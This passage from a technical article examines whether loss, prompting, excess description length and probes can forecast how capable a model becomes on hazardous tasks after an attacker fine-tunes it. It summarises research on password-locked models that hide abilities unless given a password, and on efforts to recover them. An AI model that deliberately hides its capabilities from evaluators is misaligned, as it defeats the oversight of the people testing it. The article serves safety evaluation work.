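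Donoway and colleagues give more detail in their preview of an unnamed companion paper, probably *Bits That Count*. The models included Llama 3 with one to eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. In one experiment, the researchers taught models to multiply using ordinary operator notation, then measured EDL on a target task that had previously required teaching. Training on the target task now behaved like elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

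That experiment is the best evidence that the two patterns reflect what a model already knows, because the researchers changed only the model's earlier training. It also suggests that a forecast based on one version of a model could be too low for the next. If a developer trained the new version more heavily on ordinary laboratory science, even with no thought of weapons, elicitation alone might be enough to get it to do hazardous tasks that the old version would have had to be taught.

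### Whether a reading can tell the two apart

EDL can't serve as a forecast because calculating it requires the losses from a training run and the final model's loss on new examples, and by then the evaluator can score the final model directly. EDL could still be useful if its values early in training predicted the highest score the model would eventually reach, but that would require a short training run, not just measurements on the unmodified model. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether EDL can predict that score.

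*Bits That Count* predicts when low-rank adaptation and similar methods that train fewer parameters will do worse than full fine-tuning. In the companion experiments, they fell behind once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and 1 bit in teaching. An evaluator could use such thresholds to judge whether a training run with one of these methods was likely to understate what an attacker with more resources could achieve, although Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the thresholds yet.

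EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training choices, and the analysis of it covers only supervised fine-tuning. A low value might mean that the model had little left to learn or that the run went badly. EDL is an average over the whole test set. Suppose 2% of the questions concern a dangerous pathogen, and training saves 1 bit on each of those and none on the rest. The average loss improves by only 0.02 bits, which an evaluator looking at the average would hardly notice.

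A more basic problem for any measurement is that an unmodified model can score the same whether an ability is latent or absent. Donoway and colleagues make this point about zero-shot scores, which come from questions asked directly, without examples. Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such a case by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, an evaluator would see only the weaker performance.

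More elaborate prompting doesn't always solve this. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij, Teoh and colleagues (2025) hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice tests, but on code writing only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the most resistant models. They recommend fine-tuning for capability evaluations wherever possible. These models are a special case, since most models' weaknesses don't come from training to hide an ability, but they show that a model with a low score can score high after a little fine-tuning.

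There is some evidence that better measurements can detect part of the difference. Before any fine-tuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had traces of facts that it couldn't normally recall. They used 800 medical terms, each with an arbitrary identifying code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. In its ordinary mode, the model got 2.8% of the codes right. They then asked for each code 50 times with some randomness in the answers, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was correct.

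The reading predicted how quickly the model would learn each fact. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes and the others after 11.4. In a statistical model that controlled for how common each term was, a latent fact was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned at any given point. That ratio is an average over the run, since the advantage changed during training. The model also learned facts sooner when more of the 50 answers were correct.

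But the reading was much less useful for predicting the final score. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of those with no trace. The overall figure was 71.9%, which implies that fewer than a tenth of the facts were latent. So most of what the model learned was new to it, as far as the reading could detect, and an evaluator who expected the model to learn only the latent facts would have forecast a very low score. That forecast would have been much closer for an attacker limited to two or three passes.

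Supporters of the case can reasonably reply that learning these codes is pure memorisation, and a model can't work out one code from another. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a different medical list, it got only 5.8% of the held-back terms it had previously missed. An attacker who teaches a model isolated facts must already have them, and mostly gets the same facts back. That would limit the hazard from teaching, but a model that holds many specialist facts could still help someone else who lacks them, and skills may spread to new cases more readily than codes do.

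Post-training makes results on hazardous tasks in particular harder to interpret. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after their developers' post-training. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so the program could have replaced every weight. After post-training the model scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little, so a short prompt would reveal nearly everything that fine-tuning could achieve. The researchers note that the developers had included GSM8K's training data in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

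This helps forecasts about school mathematics, which developers train their models to do well. Developers have little reason to train models on hazardous tasks and usually train them to refuse. On those tasks, a released model may be closer to the pretrained SmolLM3 than to the finished one, and prompting may reveal only part of its ability. If so, an evaluator who checked a forecasting method on mathematics and then applied it to virology would tend to underestimate the fine-tuned score.

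## Whether loss on held-out text forecasts the result

A model can score badly on a hazardous task because it refuses, misreads the question or answers in the wrong format. Loss offers a way around this, because the model doesn't have to answer anything. The evaluator takes text that the model never saw in training and records the probability the model gives to each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, after reading everything before it. Held-out loss is the average over the text,

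$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the $i$-th one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

Knowing which methods suit which problem helps a model predict the next line of a virology paper, so a model with low loss on such papers should need less fine-tuning. But loss is only a rough guide, because most of the tokens in a technical paper are ordinary English, and one model may have a lower loss than another only because it is better at academic prose.

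The evaluator also has to choose which text to measure loss on. Loss on general text, such as a sample of web pages, reflects a model's overall quality, while loss on domain text reflects how well it knows one field. Much of the research on fine-tuned scores uses pretraining loss, which developers already measure during training. For a general-purpose model, this is loss on general text.

### Compression and benchmark scores

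Loss in bits is also the length of the compressed text, as in the calculation of excess description length, so researchers often treat low loss as good compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared compression with benchmark scores across 31 public models. It measured compression on text matched to each type of benchmark, using web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning.

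Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and needs 2.0 bits for each, while another splits it into 200 tokens and needs 2.4 bits for each. The second model has the higher loss per token but compresses the passage further, to 480 bits rather than 500. Huang and colleagues therefore measured bits per character.

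Within each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was much weaker when the text came from a different area, as when mathematics scores were compared with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. The measurement also needs little text. In a test on web pages, the correlation stopped improving at about three million characters, roughly the length of five novels.

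Huang and colleagues got these scores by prompting the models and left fine-tuned scores to later work. They tested only base models, the versions before post-training, because post-training leaves a model poorly suited to predicting arbitrary text. An evaluator using loss should therefore measure it on the base model, since a helpful-only copy of the finished model may not be a good substitute. The developer has the base model, but outside evaluators may not have access to it.

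Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison on newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected the scores were misleading, because some models gave empty or badly formatted answers and others had seen benchmark-like exercises in pretraining. They fine-tuned every model on the same 4,995 examples, chosen to teach the answer format without adding knowledge, and stopped once 99% of the answers were usable. On one test, this cut a three-billion-parameter model's empty answers from 136 to 1.

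They then scored the models on several coding tasks in several programming languages, and measured loss, in bits per character, on recent code that the models had not seen. This loss now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so equal drops in loss multiply the score by about the same factor. For example, if a certain drop took a model from 20 to 25, the same drop again would take it to about 31.

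This is closer to a forecast of fine-tuned performance, but the fine-tuning was deliberately light. Like making a helpful-only version, it removes an obstacle and leaves the model's knowledge alone, so it doesn't show whether loss predicts what an attacker could gain by training hard. Xuyang and colleagues also say the fit is not accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its loss. The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, and poor for the database language SQL. They attribute the poor SQL fit to pretraining data that concentrated on Python. Hazardous biology is probably more like SQL than Python here, since it is a narrow subject that different developers' training data may cover to very different degrees.

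### Loss and harder fine-tuning

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared pretraining loss directly with scores after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned five of Meta's early LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and took each model's loss from its developer's report. They obtained the prompted scores by showing each model eight solved examples.

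| Model | Pretraining loss | Prompted score (%) | Fine-tuned score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.80 | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.75 | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.73 | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1.68 | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.62 | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 |

Loss ranks the five models correctly, but so does the prompted score, and an evaluator who had that score would not need the loss to rank them. The fine-tuned score rises by about 10 points for each 0.1 nats of loss, so a small error in measuring loss produces a noticeable error in the forecast. Yuan and colleagues warn that the losses come from different datasets and tokenisers and are not strictly comparable.

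The relationship between loss and score also changed when Yuan and colleagues trained on more data. They had several models write extra solutions to the training problems, pooled the correct ones and fine-tuned again. LLaMA 7B rose to 49.3% and LLaMA 2 7B to 50.3%, which narrowed the gap between these two models of the same size from 5.7 points to 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that with enough training data, a model's size would predict its score better than its loss does. If that holds for hazardous tasks, a difference in loss would matter less the more data an attacker had.

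Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained their own small models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked chess puzzles, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving a whole puzzle. They measured loss on human games held out from training. This was domain loss, because the models had seen only chess in pretraining.

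Across four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, lower loss went with a higher puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 in strength at the smallest amount of computing they considered and 0.99 at the largest. Loss was a less reliable guide to the score after the supervised stage alone. They summarise the results in a formula,

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

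where $R$ is the puzzle score, $L$ is pretraining loss, $C$ is the computing spent on reinforcement learning and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The curve $f$ converts loss into the score at the reference amount. The slope $g$ is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in computing, and it depends on the number of parameters, here $N$, and the number of pretraining tokens, $T$. For example, if $f(L)$ is 60 points and $g$ is 8, an attacker with a hundredth of the reference computing would reach 44.

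A forecast of hazardous capability needs a formula like this one, which includes the attacker's budget. When Shen and colleagues fitted the formula with one run left out at a time, it predicted the missing run well. It did so even though reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the models' existing preferences. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously given less than a 5% chance.

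Yuan and colleagues found that better models gained less from additional training data in mathematics, but in the chess study, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in computing. The two teams used different training methods, and scores may have been closer to a ceiling in one study. Shen and colleagues found the chess pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. However, they had pretrained that model mostly on mathematical text, and few general-purpose models would have had a comparable share of virology text in their pretraining data.

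### The emergence law

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit theory of how loss and fine-tuning interact. The paper studies emergence, in which scores on some tasks stay at chance until models pass a certain level of general ability, then start to climb. Its experiments use OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with copies saved at various points in pretraining.

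They plotted each copy's score against its pretraining loss, which was loss on general text. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores, both when prompted and after fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model late in its training could therefore stand in for a 7-billion-parameter model earlier in its own. Fine-tuning moved the point at which scores began to climb towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They describe the score with

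$$\mathrm{Perf} = A\cdot\max(E - L,\, 0) + B.$$

$\mathrm{Perf}$ is the score on the task and $L$ is the model's pretraining loss. $E$ is the threshold, the loss at which scores start to rise. $B$ is the score of a model that has not reached the threshold, usually chance, and $A$ is the number of points gained for each nat by which the loss falls below it. The threshold depends on the amount of fine-tuning data:

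$$E(D) = k\cdot\log(D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers fit $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs. $C$ is the threshold when $D$ is 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. $k$ and $\alpha$ control how fast the threshold changes as $D$ grows.

In an invented example, a four-choice test has $B = 25$ and $A = 40$ points per nat, and a model has a loss of 2.0. If the threshold for prompting is 1.9, the model's loss is above it and the model scores 25. If fine-tuning moves the threshold to 2.3, the loss is 0.3 nats below it and the model scores $40 \times 0.3 + 25 = 37$. The table extends the example with $C = 1.87$, $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and natural logarithms. Five examples represent an ordinary prompt, and the last column shows a weaker model.

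| Examples ($D$) | Threshold ($E$) | Score at loss 2.0 | Score at loss 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in the prompt | 1.90 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 28 | 25 |
| 700 | 2.30 | 37 | 29 |
| 7,000 | 2.65 | 51 | 43 |

Both models score at chance when prompted, but fine-tuning on 700 examples raises one model's score by 12 points and the other's by only 4. The best argument for using loss is that it might still separate candidate models when they all score at chance.

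Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned weaker models to forecast when stronger ones would succeed from prompting alone. They fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and checked the predicted threshold against the larger models. On all four tasks they tried, including GSM8K and a broad set of exam questions, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They could make such predictions using models trained with a quarter to half of the compute that the first successful model needed.

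Using the law to forecast a strong model's fine-tuned score from its loss is therefore an inference, though their plots of fine-tuned scores support it. The developer would still have to fine-tune smaller checkpoints on the hazardous task, with different amounts of data, before forecasting the large one's score. Snell and colleagues chose the formula to locate the threshold, and they say that accurately forecasting scores beyond it was not their main aim. An error of 0.1 nats in the loss would change the forecast score by 4 points in the invented example, but by about 10 points at the rate in Yuan and colleagues' table.

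The fit can also fail badly when data is missing. Leaving out the three smallest sets of fine-tuning data raised the error on a set of common-sense questions from 0.003 nats to almost 1 nat.

### Equal loss, different ability

The developers of OpenLLaMA trained its second version on a different mixture of text from the first. To compare the two, Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same collection of web pages. Prompted scores on the exam questions began to climb at a loss of 2.23 nats in the first version and 2.32 in the second. At 2.27 nats, a model from the second version would have started to improve, while one from the first would still have scored at chance. The two versions were otherwise very similar, and models from competing developers differ much more.

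Averaging may cause part of the problem. Two models could both have an average loss of 2.0 nats on a collection in which a tenth of the text is specialist. One might have a loss of 2.0 on all the text, and the other 1.9 on the ordinary text and 2.9 on the specialist text. The second has learned far less about the specialist subject, despite the equal average.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss hides useful signal. They trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores over the rest of its pretraining. The network received the model's scores from the first fifth of the run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens of general web text. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score. The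 usual method also had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave it the model's true future loss, which the network did not receive.

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to the flexible network and the earlier scores, and about 10% to the individual token losses. A version of the network that received average loss did no better than one that received no loss at all. Earlier scores on the task itself were more useful evidence than loss, which is a reason for caution about replacing hazardous-task scores with loss. Hu and colleagues forecast the scores of later checkpoints rather than fine-tuned ones, and they used only classification tasks.

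The error of the curves based on average loss was about four times as large on two model families that Hu and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. The team also used each method to predict which of two training runs would end with the higher score. The curves were right 64% of the time and the network 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lower loss can be a misleading forecast even within a single model family. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) tested copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving on their benchmarks as pretraining went from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after the same kind of instruction training, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions.

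They explain the reversal by arguing that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In small models they trained themselves, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had pretrained. They did not see the reversal in a seven-billion-parameter model within the same range of training text. An effect of 2% or 3% could put two similar models in the wrong order, but it would not hide a large difference in hazardous capability.

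### Loss on hazardous text

The studies described here measured loss on web pages, code, mathematics and chess, and none was designed to forecast a fine-tuned score on hazardous tasks. A proper test of whether loss can forecast such scores would need several base models whose fine-tuned scores were already known, preferably from different developers, and text newer than the models' training data. The text might not have to be dangerous. Li and colleagues found that performance on harmless questions tracked performance on sensitive ones in the two models they checked, so ordinary published biology could plausibly work too.

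Loss on general text is unlikely to be enough to forecast how hazardous a model could become after fine-tuning. If a developer filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data, the model can predict web pages very well and still know little virology. Loss on virology text should show this gap, but the model's score after fine-tuning would also depend on how quickly an attacker could restore the missing knowledge.

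Loss also doesn't measure much of what mattered in the gpt-oss tests, such as refusals, browser use and poor time management. A model could predict the text of a hacking manual well and still give up too early on a long exercise. Loss on text from the relevant domain is more likely to help forecast results on tests of knowledge, such as multiple-choice questions.

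## Whether examples in the prompt forecast the result

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but an attacker wants the model to carry out a task. Few-shot and many-shot prompting, which put solved examples in the prompt, measure performance on the task itself and take little more work than asking the questions alone. If the examples make the model much better at the task, training on them might too.

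### How far a prompt resembles training

An evaluator with 200 solved problems about failed laboratory experiments can fine-tune the model on them or paste them into the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The model gets the same information either way. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some researchers have compared in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Snell and colleagues' emergence law similarly treats a prompt as a very small fine-tuning set.

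The resemblance is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. If each laboratory problem and its answer takes 1,000 tokens, a window of 128,000 tokens holds at most 128 of them, while an attacker could train on 5,000. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) states the limit as a bound. Under its assumptions, the average gain from examples in the prompt is at most

$$I(Q; D_w) + \mathrm{KL}_0,$$

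where $I(Q; D_w)$ is the information that the examples inside the window, $D_w$, carry about the task $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}_0$ is what the model can gain by correcting its initial expectations. Examples outside the window contribute nothing. When all of them fit, no method of learning from them can beat this bound, including fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on the same examples still gives a better result, the difference is a minimum estimate of how much the model failed to use from the prompt.

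Examples in a prompt also don't change the model's weights, so the model has to read them again for every question and can't build on them through weeks of practice. A page of solved examples is a poor substitute for the kind of training OpenAI gave gpt-oss to work with a browser and a command line.

Small details of the prompt, such as the order of the examples or the layout of the answers, can change the score. A model may still refuse when the prompt includes solved examples, so the evaluator should prompt its helpful-only version.

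### Fifty variants of one model

The most direct test of few-shot prompting as a forecast comes from Zeng and colleagues (April 2025). They pretrained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned all of them on three tasks: answering common-sense questions, answering factual questions with a retrieved document that might be irrelevant, and answering factual questions from memory (closed-book question answering).

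Zeng and colleagues tested whether measurements taken before fine-tuning could predict which of two models would score higher afterward. They compared all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 models, where random guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary perplexity, which is another form of loss, was right in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task. The best few-shot score, measured with five solved examples in the prompt, was right in 70% to 77%.

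They then trained classifiers to combine five signals: two kinds of perplexity and a few-shot score on each of the three tasks. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method got right in that comparison, averaged over 20 runs, so the single-signal figures differ slightly from those above.

| Method | Common sense | With a retrieved document | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 31 | 37 | 33 |
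| Few-shot score with a retrieved document | 69 | 72 | 68 |
| Five signals combined without training | 61 | 59 | 54 |
| Best-performing type of classifier overall | 75 | 73 | 75 |

The classifier beat the few-shot score by about seven points on two tasks and by almost nothing on the third. Its results varied by four to six points between runs, so the advantage is modest. Combining the signals without training was worse than using the few-shot score alone.

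The classifier has to be trained on pairs of models whose fine-tuned scores are already known, and hardly any such pairs exist for hazardous tasks. However, a classifier trained on one of the three tasks was still right in 71% to 73% of pairs on the other two. A developer might be able to train one on harmless tasks and apply it to hazardous ones, though virology differs from common-sense questions much more than the tasks Zeng and colleagues tested differ from each other.

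### Why loss did worse than a coin

Perplexity correctly predicted which of two models would score higher after fine-tuning only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. One reason is that the variants had different pretraining objectives. Some learned to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so they had worse perplexity but often did better after fine-tuning. The five variants trained only to fill in gaps averaged 73.8 on common-sense questions after fine-tuning, against 70.6 for the five trained only to predict the next token.

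The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a similar effect. Among the variants trained only to predict the next token, a tenfold higher rate made the loss slightly worse but raised the closed-book score from 35.6 to 38.6.

An outside evaluator usually compares models that all learned to predict the next token. Zeng and colleagues list scores for every variant, including two groups of six that differ only in their mixture of pretraining text. One mixture was the full corpus, which included web pages, code, books and scientific papers. The others were web pages alone or web pages with added code, books or Wikipedia articles. Loss still did poorly within these groups, picking the better model in 36 of 86 comparisons (42%) across all pairs and all three tasks, excluding ties.

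Most of those errors involve the full mixture. In both groups, the variant trained on it had the best loss but did worse than the other variant in 29 of 30 comparisons after fine-tuning. If the held-out text came from the same mixture, that variant had an advantage on loss that didn't help it on the tasks. Among the other five mixtures, loss predicted the better variant in 35 of 56 comparisons, or about 62%. So loss still fails as a predictor when only the training data differ, at least when one model's data resemble the held-out text more closely than another's. Evaluators comparing models from different developers could easily run into this problem.

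The few-shot score with a retrieved document did somewhat better on the same two groups, getting 53 of 89 comparisons right. But without the full mixture it got 34 of 59 right, no better than loss. Much of its success across all 50 variants must therefore have come from detecting differences in objective and learning rate.

These counts depend on very small differences, since the fine-tuned scores on the task with a retrieved document ranged only from 46.6 to 49.0 across all 50 variants. The list also seems to contain errors. One variant has a closed-book score of 0.15, while the others are all above 34, and in two pairs of differently trained variants, both members of the pair have the same numbers in every column.

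### Closed-book questions

Zeng and colleagues found that few-shot closed-book scores were poor predictors even of fine-tuned closed-book scores, although one would expect them to be the best. Of the three tasks, closed-book questions are the closest to the multiple-choice tests on biology and chemistry, since many hazardous-task tests measure what a model knows.

Few-shot closed-book scores were a poor predictor of scores after fine-tuning. The five variants with the highest few-shot scores, between 21.0 and 21.7, averaged 36.6 after fine-tuning, below the average of 37.4 for all variants excluding the one with the suspect score. The five that did best after fine-tuning had unremarkable few-shot scores of about 19.5.

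One variant, trained on roughly three parts web pages to one part code, scored 1.2 on the few-shot closed-book test. After fine-tuning it scored 37.7, slightly more than the variant with the best few-shot score. Another variant with the same mixture of text but a different objective scored 20.0 with few-shot prompting, so the low score probably came from trouble following the prompt or formatting answers. An evaluator who treated the few-shot score as a measure of knowledge would have ranked this variant last, although it ranked in the upper half after fine-tuning.

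The few-shot score with a retrieved document may have worked better because that task tests how well a model uses text in its prompt, which matters for many kinds of question. This is only a guess, but it would fit the idea that few-shot scores mostly predict how readily a model picks up a task rather than which specialist facts it knows.

### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Five examples are far fewer than an attacker would train on, and prompts can now hold many more. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores on some tasks keep rising through hundreds or thousands of examples. The gains vary a great deal between tasks. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified satellite photographs 38 percentage points more accurately with many examples than with none, but it gained little on a dataset about drug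 molecules. Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o each gained an average of 17 points across all the datasets. That average is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever number of examples gave the best score on each dataset.

Prompting and fine-tuning are hard to compare fairly. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that earlier studies had used models of different sizes for the two methods. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* adds that some earlier studies fine-tuned on data that the prompted model never saw, and that test material may have been in the pretraining data.

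Two more recent studies control for most of this. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each pair labelled with one of two meaningless words. A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels, and the model had to label new pairs. It learned from the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, with up to 200 examples of each label. Accuracy on new pairs was similar for the two methods and rose at a similar speed.

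On this task, a prompt would have forecast the fine-tuned score well, but prompting and fine-tuning led to different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse the label of any example that shared a number with the new pair, or to choose a label by which of the two numbers was larger. When the examples strictly alternated between the labels, it gave every new pair the first label, apparently because it was continuing the pattern. On a balanced task, that is no better than guessing. An evaluator who uses solved multiple-choice questions as examples should therefore shuffle them and average the score over several orders.

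Confavreux and colleagues also repeated the test on other models. Several newer and larger ones learned the task less well than Llama3-8B and needed more examples, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could draw conclusions from new information in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset about fictional celebrities, the model was given statements in one direction, such as a name followed by a description, and had to supply the name from the description. It was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero because it always preferred the names it had seen as answers in training.

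Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, such as inferring "all troff are yomp" from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The advantage was smaller on reversed comparisons between nonsense objects. In a larger invented world of 110 categories, prompting was clearly better on reversals and syllogisms, but it helped very little when the model had learned only which larger category a category belonged to and had to infer everything else about it.

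Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in a prompt and write rephrasings and inferences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning, which had trailed prompting, improved substantially and in many cases beat it. The prompted score was therefore a better guide than the first fine-tuning run to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

### When prompting falls behind

Prompting tends to match or beat fine-tuning when there are few examples. The Decoder's *In-context learning proves competitive with LLM fine-tuning when data is scarce* describes a study from the Swiss university EPFL in which, with up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well at following instructions. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

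With more data, fine-tuning overtakes prompting with examples. In the same study, performance with examples in the prompt fell sharply beyond 900 examples, even in larger models, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. The point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting depends on the task and the model, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that extra examples can dilute the informative ones, especially in smaller models.

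Practical limits on prompt length are also an obstacle. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512, then ran out of memory at 1,024. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size before putting them in a prompt, because longer prompts confused the models.

More examples also fail to help when the model lacks the knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 65% on the science questions but only 23% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, even with 1,024 examples. *AdapShot* concludes that TriviaQA is extremely hard for models of that size. Solved trivia questions show a model what a good answer looks like, but they rarely contain the answer to the next question. Fine-tuning on the same questions would have the same weakness. An attacker could avoid it by training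 on a large body of text containing the missing facts, but a prompt has little room for that much text.

Many-shot prompting is therefore a better proxy for an attacker with a few hundred good examples than for one who can train on textbooks. It also predicts the results of fine-tuning better when fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has than when it teaches new ones, because prompting and fine-tuning do nearly the same thing in elicitation.

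### Ranking models and ruling models out

A prompted score can usefully rank models that differ widely, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' five LLaMA models. Zeng and colleagues' variants were all the same size and had very similar fine-tuned scores, and the best few-shot score ordered roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs incorrectly. A platform choosing which of several thousand models to test first could tolerate that error rate, but a developer choosing between two candidates that score within a few points of each other would learn little from prompted scores.

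Some of the prediction error comes from randomness in fine-tuning, not from the signal. Luo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the same model with an identical configuration can produce different results. When two models' fine-tuned scores differ by less than that random variation, no measurement taken beforehand could reliably predict which will score higher.

The prompted score is most misleading when treated as an upper limit on the score after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lifted all five LLaMA models far above their prompted scores, so even a correct ranking of the models did not indicate their final scores. An attacker can always prompt the released model in the same way, so the prompted score shows what is already possible. If fine-tuning gives a lower score than prompting, as in some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the fine-tuning was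 weak.

A model can also have knowledge that examples in a prompt fail to elicit. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that had learned facts about many subjects in pretraining, but only with an explicit grammatical cue showing which kind of fact was wanted. It failed when it had to infer this from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning it on examples about some of the subjects also fixed the problem for subjects the fine-tuning never mentioned. Few-shot prompting would have suggested that the model knew very little, when it only hadn't learned to use its knowledge in that format. Password-locked models, whose developers hide abilities on purpose, are a more extreme case.

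A short trial of fine-tuning would test for this directly. *TuneAhead*, presented at ICML in 2026, forecasts the outcome of a training run from features of the dataset and a short, standardised trial. Luo and colleagues argue that such trials help only when they provide information about the course of training that the model and data do not already provide. A trial probably would do so for the variant that scored 1.2 on closed-book questions, since a model that already holds the answers should improve within the first few steps. A trial takes more compute than a prompt, but far less than a full fine-tuning test, and requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

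## Whether probes on internal activations forecast the result

A model can score badly on prompted questions and still hold most of the answers, as the variant that scored 1.2 on closed-book questions did. An evaluator who has the weights can look for this knowledge by training a probe on the model's activations, without having it answer questions.

### How a linear probe works

As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model holds information about which continent a place is in. They run the model on a few hundred place names, record one layer's activation for each name, and label it with the correct continent. Then they fit a small classifier,

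$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ has a row of weights for each continent and $b$ has a constant for each. Each continent's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, which is why the probe counts as linear. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only $W$ and $b$ change during fitting. The model itself stays frozen, so the evaluator runs it once on each name and can do the rest on an ordinary computer.

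A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can often fit those examples perfectly even if their labels are random. If the probe predicts whether a place is in Europe, the evaluator therefore scores it on places it didn't train on. The evaluator should also choose the layer using only the training places, because trying forty layers and reporting the best score on the held-out places would overstate the probe's accuracy. The score also needs a baseline, since 80% accuracy means little if always guessing Europe would score 75%.

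A probe can reveal knowledge that the model's answers don't show, because the evaluator can record the activation before the model starts to answer. Like loss, a probe's result is little affected by refusals or badly formatted answers.

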